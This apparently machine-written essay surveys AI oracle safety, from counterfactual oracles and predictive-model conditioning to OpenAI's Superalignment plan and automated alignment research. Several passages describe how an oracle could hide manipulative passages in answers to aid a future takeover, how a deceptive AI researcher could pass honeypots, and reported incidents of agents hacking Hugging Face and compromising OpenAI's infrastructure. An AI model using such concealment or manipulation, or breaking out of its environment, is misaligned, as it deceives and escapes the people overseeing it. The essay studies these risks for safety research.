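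Wei Dai pointed out that an AI in a world with an erasure must have an unusual reason to try to influence people in a world without one. It has to be willing to accept a loss in its own world for the sake of a world that might have existed instead. Decision theorists study this kind of choice in a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A stranger tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks you for $100. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay after tails. An AI that would pay the stranger might also write to people in a world without an erasure.

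The unfriendly AI can also influence the oracle by controlling its score. Suppose an honest prediction of the paper usually scores 0.6 out of 1, and the AI would give 1 to any answer that helps it and 0 to any other. An answer written entirely for the AI's benefit would score 0 without a takeover, so it has a higher expected score than the honest one only if the chance of a takeover is above 37.5%. But if adding a short hidden passage to the honest prediction lowers its usual score by 0.01, a 1% chance of a takeover is enough to make the passage worthwhile.

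The message can also travel further back if people use many oracles with overlapping prediction periods. An AI that takes over in 2040 could influence a prediction made in 2039, which could influence one made in 2038, and so on. cousin_it concluded that humanity shouldn't use any oracle that gives long answers, and that it would be especially bad if a Friendly AI project depended on one. Wei Dai thought this too absolute, because such an oracle might still be the best option, depending on the probabilities.

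cousin_it proposed a rule against the chain, which he called a big improvement. Whenever an oracle that predicts *N* days ahead has an erasure, everyone stops using oracles for *N* days. The worlds the oracles predict then contain no other working oracle to pass a message along. The rule still leaves the single-step risk that the unfriendly AI arises within the original *N* days. Shorter periods reduce that risk roughly in proportion, so if the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, it is about 0.02% a week. But the oracle can predict only what people produce, and they can't produce a year's research in a week. The questions that would help friendliness research most are therefore the riskiest to ask. People later raised the same worry about language models that predict research.

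### Whether the idea carries over to other systems

Some critics doubted that the counterfactual oracle taught anyone much about AI safety in general. They saw it as clever engineering that would fail against a superintelligence if its designers overlooked anything. For example, it relies on an automatic scoring system that the oracle can't tamper with, and on people being able to shut the oracle down after it has had time to think. The critics thought more highly of research on AIs that learn what a person wants by cooperating with that person. Such research might not work as it stands, but it contains an idea that applies to many kinds of AI.

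People can seal an oracle's answer because it is only text, but they can't seal the actions of a robot or an automated company and still find out how well those actions worked. One generalisation lets an AI act but has it ignore chosen routes of influence. For example, if people don't want an AI to interfere with its off switch, they could have it evaluate each plan as though the switch would be in the position it would have been in if the AI had done nothing. But somebody has to list the routes in advance, and the AI needs enough data to tell them apart.

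During the contest, Wei Dai noticed that his own questions were beginning to look like ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. He asked whether it would ever make sense to build this on top of a reward-seeking AI rather than train the system on examples directly.

There is a fairly good answer to this. A system that learns only from old examples may fail when the world changes. Erasures randomly sample the questions people are asking now, and the random device chooses after the oracle has answered. The oracle can't tell which questions will be marked, so it can't behave well only on those. The simulated AI that acted Friendly until its test was over would have no end of testing to wait for. This advantage doesn't depend on the rest of the design, so developers could use similar random checks on other systems whose mistakes are survivable.

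A counterfactual oracle learns slowly because it is rewarded only for answers that are erased before anyone reads them. With 200 questions and a 5% chance of erasure, it gets about 10 useful training examples. If its developers also record a reward of zero for the roughly 190 answers that people read, the oracle may learn that good answers are worthless, so it seems better to leave those answers out of the training.

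### What training leaves open

The formula for *R*′ shows that a counterfactual oracle gains no reward by manipulating people, but not that developers can produce an oracle that cares only about *R*′. Rubi and Johannes, who worked on the problem in a research programme with Hubinger as a mentor, argued that training doesn't ensure that an oracle will care only about *R*′.

Suppose developers train an oracle on 10,000 questions about past events, which its predictions can't have affected. Training could produce an oracle that predicts what will happen if nobody hears its prediction. It could also produce one that predicts what will happen once people have heard it, and chooses whichever self-confirming answer is easiest to get right. Both would give the same 10,000 answers, so the training gives the developers no reason to expect one rather than the other. They may find out which one they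 have only when people start acting on its predictions.

Rubi and Johannes call the first kind *consequence-blind* and regard it as the safest. Training with erasures is one way to try to produce it, because the oracle practises on predictions that would have influenced people if anyone had read them. But Rubi and Johannes thought a fully consequence-blind oracle was unlikely to arise by default, and they didn't know how to make training more likely to produce one. Oracles can also differ in how far ahead they care. A *myopic* oracle considers only the current question. One that cares about its record over many questions may try to get easier ones, as Bostrom had warned, or stop people from asking more. Erasures don't rule this out, because an oracle can describe the erased world in a way that steers people in the real one.

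Christiano had made a related complaint during the contest. He wanted arguments that a model with the desired property exists and that training will find it, rather than arguments that a model won't manipulate because manipulation fails to earn a high reward. Hubinger conceded in the same discussion that his proposal couldn't give this guarantee. He expected most models that learn to pursue goals of their own to care about things besides what happens after an erasure.

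Rubi and Johannes also considered an oracle that predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want answers, so they would build another oracle. A world where nobody can build any oracle would be very different from ours, and developers couldn't collect examples from it. Rubi and Johannes thought such a world could still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying dangerous AI. They also suggested predicting a world that uses a much simpler oracle. A commenter preferred a world in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, because people there would have no reason to build more of them.

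They also gave some reasons for hope. To get the best score by influencing people, an oracle has to estimate the probabilities and then calculate what to report. Reporting the estimates themselves takes less computation and scores equally well in training, so training may favour it. They added that self-confirming predictions will often be fairly acceptable to their readers, because people who dislike a forecast usually try to stop it from coming true. A falling market is an exception, since each investor may have good reason to sell even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

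A commenter thought it obvious that oracles would be myopic by default. The reply was that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in the training pushes a model towards myopia and nobody had a way to test for it. That seems a fair summary of the situation in 2023. Armstrong's assumption that people can give an oracle its goal may prove true in practice, but nobody had shown how to ensure this.

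### Better scoring instead of erasure

People can't use a prediction that has been erased, so researchers have also looked for ways to score predictions that people do read. Ordinary scoring rules can fail badly for these predictions. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the oracle reports that it is certain to survive, because depositors stay calm. If the oracle reports certain failure, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 80%. Between these extremes, a reported failure probability of *p* produces a real probability of 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

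The only self-confirming report is 50%. Under a standard rule, an oracle that reports a probability *p* of failure loses (1 − *p*)² points if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives, so it loses 0.25 points either way by reporting 50%. If it reports certain failure, it loses nothing if the bank fails and 1 point if it survives, an average of 0.2. It also loses 0.2 on average if it reports certain survival. The oracle therefore scores best by claiming certainty it doesn't have, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it.

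For yes-or-no questions, people can partially solve this problem if a report can have only a limited effect on the outcome. They can design a scoring rule that makes the best report come as close as they like to the probability it produces. No scoring rule can guarantee this with three or more possible outcomes. Such a rule only makes the report honest, so if several honest reports are possible, as with the rising and falling share prices, the oracle still decides which one comes true.

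A system can also arrive at a self-confirming report without searching for one. Suppose developers keep retraining a model on the latest results for many similar banks. If it starts by reporting a 90% chance of failure, its next reports will be 74%, about 64% and about 59%, and they will eventually settle at 50%. Christiano said during the contest that normal training converges in this way, and asked why that was bad. He was worried about powerful optimisation working against people. The model that drifts to 50% doesn't raise that worry, because it isn't searching for ways to influence anyone, but depositors may still lose their savings.

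Another approach makes two oracles compete by rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Making the world more predictable raises both scores equally, so neither oracle gains by doing it. Hubinger had proposed something similar for his contest entry, but he admitted that subtracting a term the model can't affect makes no difference to ordinary training. It helps only if the model's goal is already the reward its developers specified, and Rubi and Johannes said nobody could ensure that.

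## Asking a language model to predict future alignment research

Nobody knew how to train an oracle whose only goal was a high score on answers people never read. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people who wanted predictions of future research could try language models like it. Such a model continues a document from its opening by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text.

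Language models revived the oracle proposal in a new form. A researcher could type the title page of an alignment textbook dated 2060 and let the model write the book. In 2010, getting such a book would have required a boxed superintelligence with its own goals, but a model that only continues documents might have none.

### Simulators

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay that supplied much of the vocabulary for this approach. As Scott Alexander (2023) explained in *Janus Simulators*, earlier writers had spent years arguing over whether an agent, a genie or an oracle would be safest, and janus argued that GPT is a simulator rather than any of these. A simulator produces whatever characters the text calls for. Given the start of a conversation between a doctor and a patient, it writes both parts. The doctor may be trying to save the patient, but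 the model will write the patient's death if the story seems to be going that way.

On this view, a good enough predictor can imitate a writer with any goals, even ones that conflict with those of the last writer it imitated. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a 2022 post, credits janus with the resulting strategy of having the model simulate a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher. But because the model can imitate writers with any goals, prediction alone does not ensure that the imitated researcher is honest or well-meaning.

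### Conditioning is not asking

*Conditioning* a predictive model means giving it a context and sampling what would probably follow. If *c* is the context and *x* is a possible continuation, the model estimates

*P*(*x* | *c*) = *P*(*c* followed by *x*) / *P*(*c*)

which is the share of documents beginning with *c* that go on to *x*. The formula contains nothing about whether *x* is true. A model that receives the words "The cure for baldness is" may well continue with an advertisement, because that is where such sentences often appear. It gives true answers only when the people who write that kind of document usually write the truth.

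*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest treatment of the approach. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it generated text saying that there is no single solution. This is quite a good prediction, since a paper with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution. They then added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. This time the model generated a description of a report that presented a full solution, with a general outline of its contents. The longer title had changed the kind of document the model was imitating, but Hubinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had also produced the model's best attempt at a solution.

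They compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The program can predict that a diamond will still appear on the screen tomorrow, but a thief may have taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. A language model's "camera" is the process that collects its training text. Users can therefore condition the model on observations, such as a news report that a company has solved alignment, but not on the fact that the company has solved it. The report could equally come from a world where the company is mistaken or an AI has fooled it. A reader of Jermyn's earlier work made the same point.

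Conditioning also changes what the model infers about earlier events. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. Similarly, if the context describes a researcher starting a project and then gives the date of her final report a year later, a good predictor has to infer roughly what she did in between. The method might therefore produce research that nobody has done yet, and users have to consider every kind of history that could have led to the document they ask for.

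### Alice, and a textbook from two thousand years ahead

Evan Hubinger had asked how one might use such a model to find out whether an agent it simulates is deceptive. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, answered with a character, Alice, who introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher. If she does well on a set of research tasks, she may be what she claims, but she may also be overconfident, or a hostile AI waiting for an opportunity.

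To make the overconfident Alice less likely, Jermyn added to the prompt that other people had verified her proofs of several unsolved theorems. The operators could then ask her for some of those proofs and run them through their own checker. He designed honeypots to detect the hostile Alice. In one, a country that is badly losing a war offers control to an AI in return for help. A hostile Alice should accept, and the operators would find out whether she did by having the model predict what people in that world see afterwards. Jermyn kept the details sparse because each detail gives Alice another chance to notice something odd. He admitted that the method wouldn't catch an Alice who steers human culture so gently over a million years that people think every step was their own choice.

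In his other proposal, which doesn't involve a superhuman Alice, operators would describe to the model a world in which people work on alignment for about two thousand years without building dangerous AI, and then ask for that world's textbook. They could sample several versions, each from a slightly different history, and compare them. They would check the proofs by machine.

One reader thought this was science fiction even by LessWrong's standards. Either the model would have to simulate two thousand years of history, which would take an impossible amount of computation, or the prompt would only lead it to make things up, which seemed no safer than simply asking for a textbook. The reply was that "simulation" was meant loosely, and that the model would need to represent in detail how people think, but not individual cells. This only partly answers the objection. A model that can't do two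 thousand years of research, or find a shortcut to its results, can still produce a book that looks like the product of that research, and readers would have trouble telling the difference.

The same reader asked why nobody could just question the model directly. Someone answered that the model only predicts the next piece of text, so there is "no guarantee that you can ask it a question and get a true answer."

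### Who wrote the textbook?

Suppose a model receives the heading "alignment textbook, 2060". The weights in the following table are invented for illustration. In the last column, the prompt also says that the book's authors have proved ten famous conjectures. The example assumes that this would be true of half the textbooks written by AIs and a tenth of those written by people.

| Author of the text | Heading only | Fiction excluded | Fiction excluded, ten conjectures proved |
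|---|---|---|---|
| Someone today, writing fiction | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| A future AI | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| Future people | 3% | 30% | 8% |

With only the heading, the model writes present-day fiction nine times out of ten. Excluding fiction leaves a weight of 7 for an AI author and 3 for any other author, so an AI is the author 7/(7 + 3) = 70% of the time. The line about the conjectures makes a confused author less likely, as Jermyn intended, but it also changes the weights to 3.5 and 0.3, which raises the AI's share to about 92%. If half of the future AIs are misaligned, a researcher who uses the longest prompt gets a misaligned author in about 46% of samples.

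The large weight on fiction is realistic in one respect, because every document dated 2060 in a model's training text was written by someone pretending. For this reason, a commenter on Johannes Treutlein's *Training goals for large language models* was pessimistic about prompting for a textbook from a hundred years ahead. When he searched LessWrong for posts that claimed to come from the future, the first result was a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future".

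Hubinger and colleagues found weak evidence that GPT-3.5 treats text with a future date as fiction. It often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But the pattern was erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it did not flag snow in New York in July. The researchers had planned to illustrate their method with a future date, but removed the example because they were no longer sure the date had any effect.

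Developers could probably train a model to do better by showing it text in chronological order, so that it always has to predict what comes later, or by labeling every document with its true date and web address. A user could then ask for an Alignment Forum page labeled 2060. The prompt could also include later discussion of the textbook, technical reviews, and signed statements from researchers who accept its solution. Hubinger and colleagues expected measures like these to solve the problem of fiction. In the example, that moves the user from the second column of the table to the third.

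### The misaligned author

The central argument of *Conditioning Predictive Models* concerns the 70%. It assumes that the model really is a predictor, with no aims of its own, and goes roughly like this:

1. The model outputs what the likeliest author of the requested document would write.
2. As AIs improve, they become the likeliest authors of exceptionally good work. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people, and in 2022 almost certainly by a computer.
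3. A full solution to alignment within a year or so would be exceptional work, and people are unlikely to produce it that quickly.
4. Some future AIs may be misaligned, and one of them could publish a false solution meant to manipulate anyone who reads a prediction of it.
5. A request for a full solution may therefore return the model's best guess at that false solution.

cousin_it raised a version of this worry about oracles in 2019. It applies to any model that can represent the possibility that a hostile AI exists, even if the model isn't superintelligent and has never seen text by such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. His advice would be unsafe to follow even though he is only human, and several hundred such people might be a serious danger.

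GPT-3.5 already attributed some text to machines. For example, it ended a bland article on the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it. However, its developers had trained it further after first training it to predict text, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

The argument implies that conditioning would work only in worlds that would have been fine without it, because predicting what future AIs write is fairly safe if most of them will be safe and dangerous if most of them will be dangerous. To be useful, conditioning has to make people, or at least well-meaning AIs, more likely authors of the predicted text than dangerous AIs.

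### Remedies and the floor beneath them

Most of the remedies describe a world in which people keep working but AI doesn't advance. The prompt might include news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that a solar flare or a nuclear war has set civilisation back while a group of alignment researchers survives. These events don't have to be desirable. The researchers in the predicted world don't need the means to put their findings into practice, because people in the real world can do that.

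These prompts can make an AI author more likely if an AI that can fake any news already exists in secret. Suppose that, in the invented weights, this AI has 1 of the 7 points for AI authors, and AIs that people build later have the other 6. The prompt now includes a report that the chip factories are gone. If the report would appear in 1% of the worlds where people write the textbook, their weight falls from 3 to 0.03. If it would appear in 0.05% of the worlds where an AI built later writes the textbook, that weight falls from 6 to 0.003. The secret AI keeps its full point because it can fake the report whenever researchers are going to ask for it. An AI is then the author 97% of the time, up from 70%. If the report were much less surprising, appearing in 50% and 2.5% of those worlds, an AI would be the author 43% of the time.

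So the situation described in the prompt must be at least as likely as a hostile AI already being in control. Both likelihoods are the model's estimates, not the user's, and a model that knows a lot about international politics may consider a nuclear war far less likely than its users do. Hubinger and colleagues add that the limit is less strict than the calculation suggests, because a real hostile AI wouldn't know exactly what people will ask for and couldn't fake it perfectly.

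Training a model only on older text and having it predict only the past would lower this floor, since a secret superintelligence was less plausible in 2015, but it would also discard the newest data. Developers could instead keep recent text but remove everything AIs wrote, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. But some AI text would probably get through, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

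Users could also accept AI authors but make good ones more likely, for instance by conditioning on news that every major laboratory has adopted a particular safe method. They would need to know which method to name, and if they knew that, they might be able to use it themselves. They could ask the model what to condition on, which is asking for less than a full solution, but they would still have to trust whoever it predicted as the author of the advice. Requiring a machine-checkable proof helps no more than it did with Christiano's Hal, because there is still no formula for friendliness.

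Dividing the work looks more promising. Users could run many predictions side by side, each covering a short period and a small part of the problem. They couldn't pass the results from one run to the next, because a year's research appearing overnight would be much stranger than the same research appearing over a year, and the model would have to infer a cause. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn's follow-up post, described the same difficulty of introducing future research into the past without making a malicious AI the most likely explanation. Using many runs also raises the chance that at least one has a hostile author. If each run has an independent 1% chance of this, users should expect about one such run in every hundred.

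Whoever wrote the text, a model might give some probability to the hypothesis that its training data comes from a simulation whose operators can change what happens next, which is one of the dangers. No prompt can rule this out, since the simulation could contain the same prompt. Hubinger and colleagues thought the only real protection would be a model that takes its "camera" to be a particular physical process, and that confirming this would probably require tools for inspecting the model's internals.

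### The limit of what people could have written

If users avoid predictions of AI-written text, they can get only what people could have written. This limit is looser than the counterfactual oracle's, which depended on a real team. A conditioned model can predict what people who have never existed would write, such as a large group of the most capable researchers working in perfect conditions for five years. Hubinger and his co-authors hoped to reach about this level, which they called "max human".

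Even a much weaker model could be useful, for example by imitating one researcher who is always well rested and in a good mood. People work much better on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of good days would help with designing experiments, criticising arguments or writing code.

Asking for work that no group of people could have written is dangerous as well as unhelpful, because the model would have to predict a document by some other author, such as an AI. Asking for more than the model can deliver has the same problem. If the model can't solve alignment, the title "A full solution" won't improve its work, but will make an AI a more likely author. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommended trying increasingly improbable prompts and stopping once the output no longer improves.

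This method can't solve friendliness if the problem would take even the best team a century. Hubinger and his co-authors hoped that human-level research from one generation of models would be enough to make the next generation safe, and that people would then use other methods. They did not expect to align arbitrarily powerful systems this way.

They also argued against waiting for people to do the research, because predicted researchers can finish before a less careful company builds something dangerous. But that company may soon have an equally good predictor, and a single bad prompt is enough to misuse it. Even someone on the careful team might ask what his great-grandchildren will be like, or what share prices will be when he retires, and get back a message from a hostile AI.

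### After instruction training

The approach depends on the model being a predictor, but when the paper came out, developers were already training models in ways that could change this. GPT-3.5 had gone through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated ones more frequent. Hubinger and colleagues considered two possible results. The model might remain a predictor but behave as if it always had a certain prompt, which they called the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Or it might become an agent that pursues high ratings or some other goal. They found the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and warned that if it was false, their methods for making a predictor safe would no longer apply.

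There is a mathematical argument for the hypothesis, which they took from work by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original predictions. With the right form of penalty, training tends towards a model in which

new weight = old weight × *e*^(reward/*β*)

where a larger *β* means a stronger penalty. This is the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, with the reward in the place of the evidence.

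In the invented example, suppose people give a reward of 3 to any convincing textbook and 0 to obvious fiction. With *β* = 1, the share of fiction falls from 90% to 31%, and the AI's share rises from 7% to 48%. With *β* = 0.5, fiction falls to 2% and the AI's share reaches 68%, close to the 70% that came from excluding fiction. If people like the AI's book slightly better and reward it with 3.5, its share rises to 86%. So even if the hypothesis is true, training on ratings favors whatever convinces the raters and doesn't remove the misaligned author. The user also no longer has a written prompt to check for clues about what the model is imitating.

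Companies also went against the paper's main advice, to have models predict people and never AIs. ChatGPT and its competitors present themselves as AI assistants. There are good reasons for this. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that a machine that claims to be human could badly mislead users, and suggested having one model predict a human's answer and another reword it as an assistant's.

From about 2024, developers relied much more on reinforcement learning with tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding. A solution that passes the tests is rewarded whether or not any person would have written it. At least in areas with automatic checking, the model is therefore no longer limited to what a person would write, but this also removes the main reason to expect its output to be as safe as a person's. Once assistants would attempt a research task on request, alignment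 researchers had little reason to present the request as a page from 2060. A few projects, such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, still aim to build a pure predictor, but most people who use language models for alignment research now give them instructions.

Prediction still shapes these models, because developers begin by training them to predict text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that varied what this text said about AI. The experimenters then asked the models to choose between actions in situations where one choice was misaligned. Models trained on the ordinary mixture of text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about AIs behaving badly raised this to 51%, and adding documents about AIs behaving well lowered it to 9%. The improvement carried over to questions from textbooks for which the experimenters had written no matching documents. Later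 training to turn the models into assistants weakened the effects but didn't eliminate them.

The models in this experiment chose actions and did not write research, so the figures can't be applied directly to the textbook example. But they are relevant to the remedy of making well-meaning AI authors more likely. Hubinger and his co-authors wanted to do that in the prompt, where each improbable piece of good news also makes a hidden hostile AI a more likely explanation. Developers who do it in the training text may avoid part of that problem, because they change what the model predicts about AIs in general and don't have to insist on one unlikely event. The results also suggest that training a model on what alignment researchers have written about deceptive AIs does no great harm, provided the training text also includes enough about well-meaning ones.

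## From oracle to automated alignment researcher

A researcher who can give a language model instructions doesn't need it to be superintelligent, because she can ask for one experiment, look at the result, and ask for another. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a plan based on this idea. In business, a minimum viable product is the first version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's equivalent would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

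A few months later this became OpenAI's official approach. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that it would probably be very hard to find a solution that keeps working however capable AI becomes. They aimed instead to build a system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and to leave more and more of the search to it. Researchers would gradually shift from producing alignment research to reviewing what AI produced.

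People wanted an oracle because it would know things they didn't. An automated alignment researcher needs to be only about as good as a strong human colleague, and its advantage is that developers can run thousands of copies, all working quickly. Suppose a team wants to know whether a change in training makes models more honest. An oracle would tell them the answer, while an automated researcher would write the code, train forty small models with the change and forty without, and report the results. It would also hand over a record of what it did, so the team could rerun any part it doubted.

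### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would pursue the plan and try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and align superintelligence step by step. The host of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) said the team would use the researcher "to solve the rest of the problem".

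The team also had to make sure that the first automated researcher was aligned. The team planned to train the model with AI help on tasks that people find hard to judge, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests detected them. OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing other machine learning and safety experts that the team had solved it.

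OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the four years. This was less generous than it sounds, because AI companies keep buying more computing power. If a company's total doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 total is a tenth of its 2024 total and a fortieth of its 2026 total. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received even the promised amount. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it.

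The plan was still untested because nobody had built the automated researcher. It had always depended on a company choosing to use computing power for safety rather than for products.

Leike moved to Anthropic, where his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety also relies on AI systems to help people judge what other AI systems produce. OpenAI widened its goal to an automated AI researcher that would work on both deep learning and alignment, due by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Superalignment had planned to solve the alignment problem by July 2027, eight months before the new date, with an automated researcher doing most of the work.

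### What the plan assumes

The plan depends on four premises:

1. An AI that is too weak to be dangerous can do useful alignment research.
2. People, perhaps with help from other AIs, can tell whether the research is good.
3. Each generation of AI researchers can help make the next, more capable generation safe.
4. All this happens before someone builds a system that nobody can control.

OpenAI had several reasons in 2022 to expect useful work from fairly safe systems. The systems would need human-level ability only in the relevant areas, which should make them easier to align than systems much smarter than people. Language models had also learned a lot about human values from the internet, and they didn't pursue their own goals unless someone turned them into agents. If these reasons are sound, most of Yudkowsky's argument that an oracle has to be FAI-complete doesn't apply to the plan,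 because an automated researcher has to do only the next piece of work.

Models have become useful. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

But OpenAI had also admitted that the least capable models that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous if they weren't properly aligned. This has looked more plausible since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Shirin Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI could still stop the models, so they were weak enough in the most important sense. But systems that do useful research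 are no longer well described as too weak to be dangerous, so the premise now has to be that people can control them while they work.

Leike argued on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". Christiano made a similar assumption with Hal in 2010, but his arbiter had to be right about a finished AI the first time. By contrast, reviewers who misjudge an experiment may find out within days, and the mistake does little harm if nobody has built anything important on it.

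To support the premise about generations, people would have test results instead of the proofs Yudkowsky wanted before each rewrite. If each generation had an independent 95% chance of producing a well-aligned successor, all ten of ten generations would succeed only about 60% of the time. The real chance could be higher, because a good generation can find earlier generations' mistakes. It could also be lower. OpenAI warned that using AI to help with evaluation might amplify even subtle biases in the helper. All later generations would then inherit those biases.

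### Carlsmith's case for trying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest argument for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses *alignment MVP*, from Leike's "minimum viable product", to mean AI labour that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP is worth aiming for whether or not people could work out how to align a superintelligence without help from AI. If they could, they could also build an alignment MVP, because that is no harder, and it would help them finish sooner. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP and get its help with the rest.

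This is a good argument about what people can do, but they could still believe they have an alignment MVP when they don't. Carlsmith points out that a human researcher usually has good evidence that her colleagues are trying to do good research, and she relies on this when she reads their papers. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI. In his analogy, a detective believes an alibi partly because it contains more consistent detail than the suspect could have invented, but a superintelligent suspect could have invented it.

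How much evidence of this kind people need depends on how well they can judge the research. Some research produces a score, such as how often a model cheats on its tests. Most experimental alignment research is more like biology or physics. For example, when researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in other ways, others could repeat the experiment and test explanations. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating such work, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Experiments on AI are also fast, and researchers can examine and alter the inside of a model far more easily than neuroscientists can examine and alter a brain.

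He worries more about what he calls *conceptual research*, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include philosophy, predictions of the far future, and alignment work such as Google DeepMind's overall approach. Relativity doesn't count, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose standard an AI "at the level of top human experts" should meet.

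Much of what Yudkowsky meant by friendliness research is conceptual in this sense. No experiment can show whether extrapolated volition is the right goal, although mathematicians can check a theorem about goals that survive self-modification. Automated researchers therefore look most promising for experiments on trained models, a kind of alignment research that hardly existed when people first proposed asking an oracle for help.

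Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using a huge amount of it to find better ways of judging the rest of the research. Researchers might keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to arrive at the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. They could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, to learn how far good behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't. He thinks this isn't circular, and compares it to building an AI that does physics, which people can do without first doing most of physics themselves.

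The plan still assumes that readers who learn to catch planted mistakes will also catch the unplanted ones in the arguments that matter most, where there will be no answer key. The experiments would also be misleading if the AI deliberately behaved well in them. Carlsmith hopes that early automated researchers won't have hidden aims, or that people will detect and remove such aims. As a frightening last resort, he considers getting useful work from an untrustworthy AI and checking all of it.

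Carlsmith's remaining condition is resources. Alignment is a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Companies also have to set up the tools, commit the computing power and allow enough time. Carlsmith has no clever solution and says people simply have to do it. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that this condition is at least as hard to meet as the others.

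*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that the handover from people to AI systems might seem to go well at first, and that people could then become complacent. People already miss many errors in what models write, and such errors will matter more when models write about how to align a superintelligence.

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* considered help from weak AI a major reason for optimism, but still wanted people to keep doing alignment research themselves. Among other benefits, a field that has already done a lot of alignment research would know better how to automate it.

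### How the automated researcher differs from the oracle

| | Oracle in the 2012 studies | Automated alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Superintelligent | About that of a human expert |
| Isolation | A box, ideally with no connection to the outside | A restricted computing environment with tools and sometimes internet access |
| Form of output | A short answer, or perhaps a design | Code, experiments, data and written reports |
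| Number of copies | One, or a few to compare | Thousands |
| Research requested | A theory, a finished design or a judgment on a design | A long series of smaller tasks |
| Source of trust | Confinement, harmless goals and random checks | Review of the work, monitoring, and tests of how the model behaves |

Some of the old problems of how to restrict an oracle no longer apply to automated researchers. The Oxford researchers wanted "stay in the box" to rule out copies of the oracle, but researchers at OpenAI now deliberately run several agents at once, and those agents start further agents. Limiting an AI to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would make it useless for writing code. An automated researcher also can't be told to affect the world only by answering questions, because its job is to run experiments.

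The shift from oracle to automated alignment researcher happened gradually. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that a model would not need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research, but in the same document it described a model that browsed the web to help people check facts.

Confinement is still an issue. On 20 July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran the isolated environments for training. The Oxford researchers wanted a definition of the box that an oracle could adopt as part of its goals, whereas OpenAI needed confinement that works whatever an agent's goals are, which is closer to ordinary computer security.

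Trust now depends heavily on automation as well. The Oxford paper's gatekeeper, with a finger on the detonator, was supposed to watch a single machine, whereas about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents could carry it out, and blocked about 21,000 of roughly a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

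### Faster alignment, faster everything else

A decade ago, people who worried about timing mostly feared that a careful team would lose to rivals who cut corners. An automated alignment researcher also creates a problem even without rivals, because the skills it needs are largely the skills that make AI more capable.

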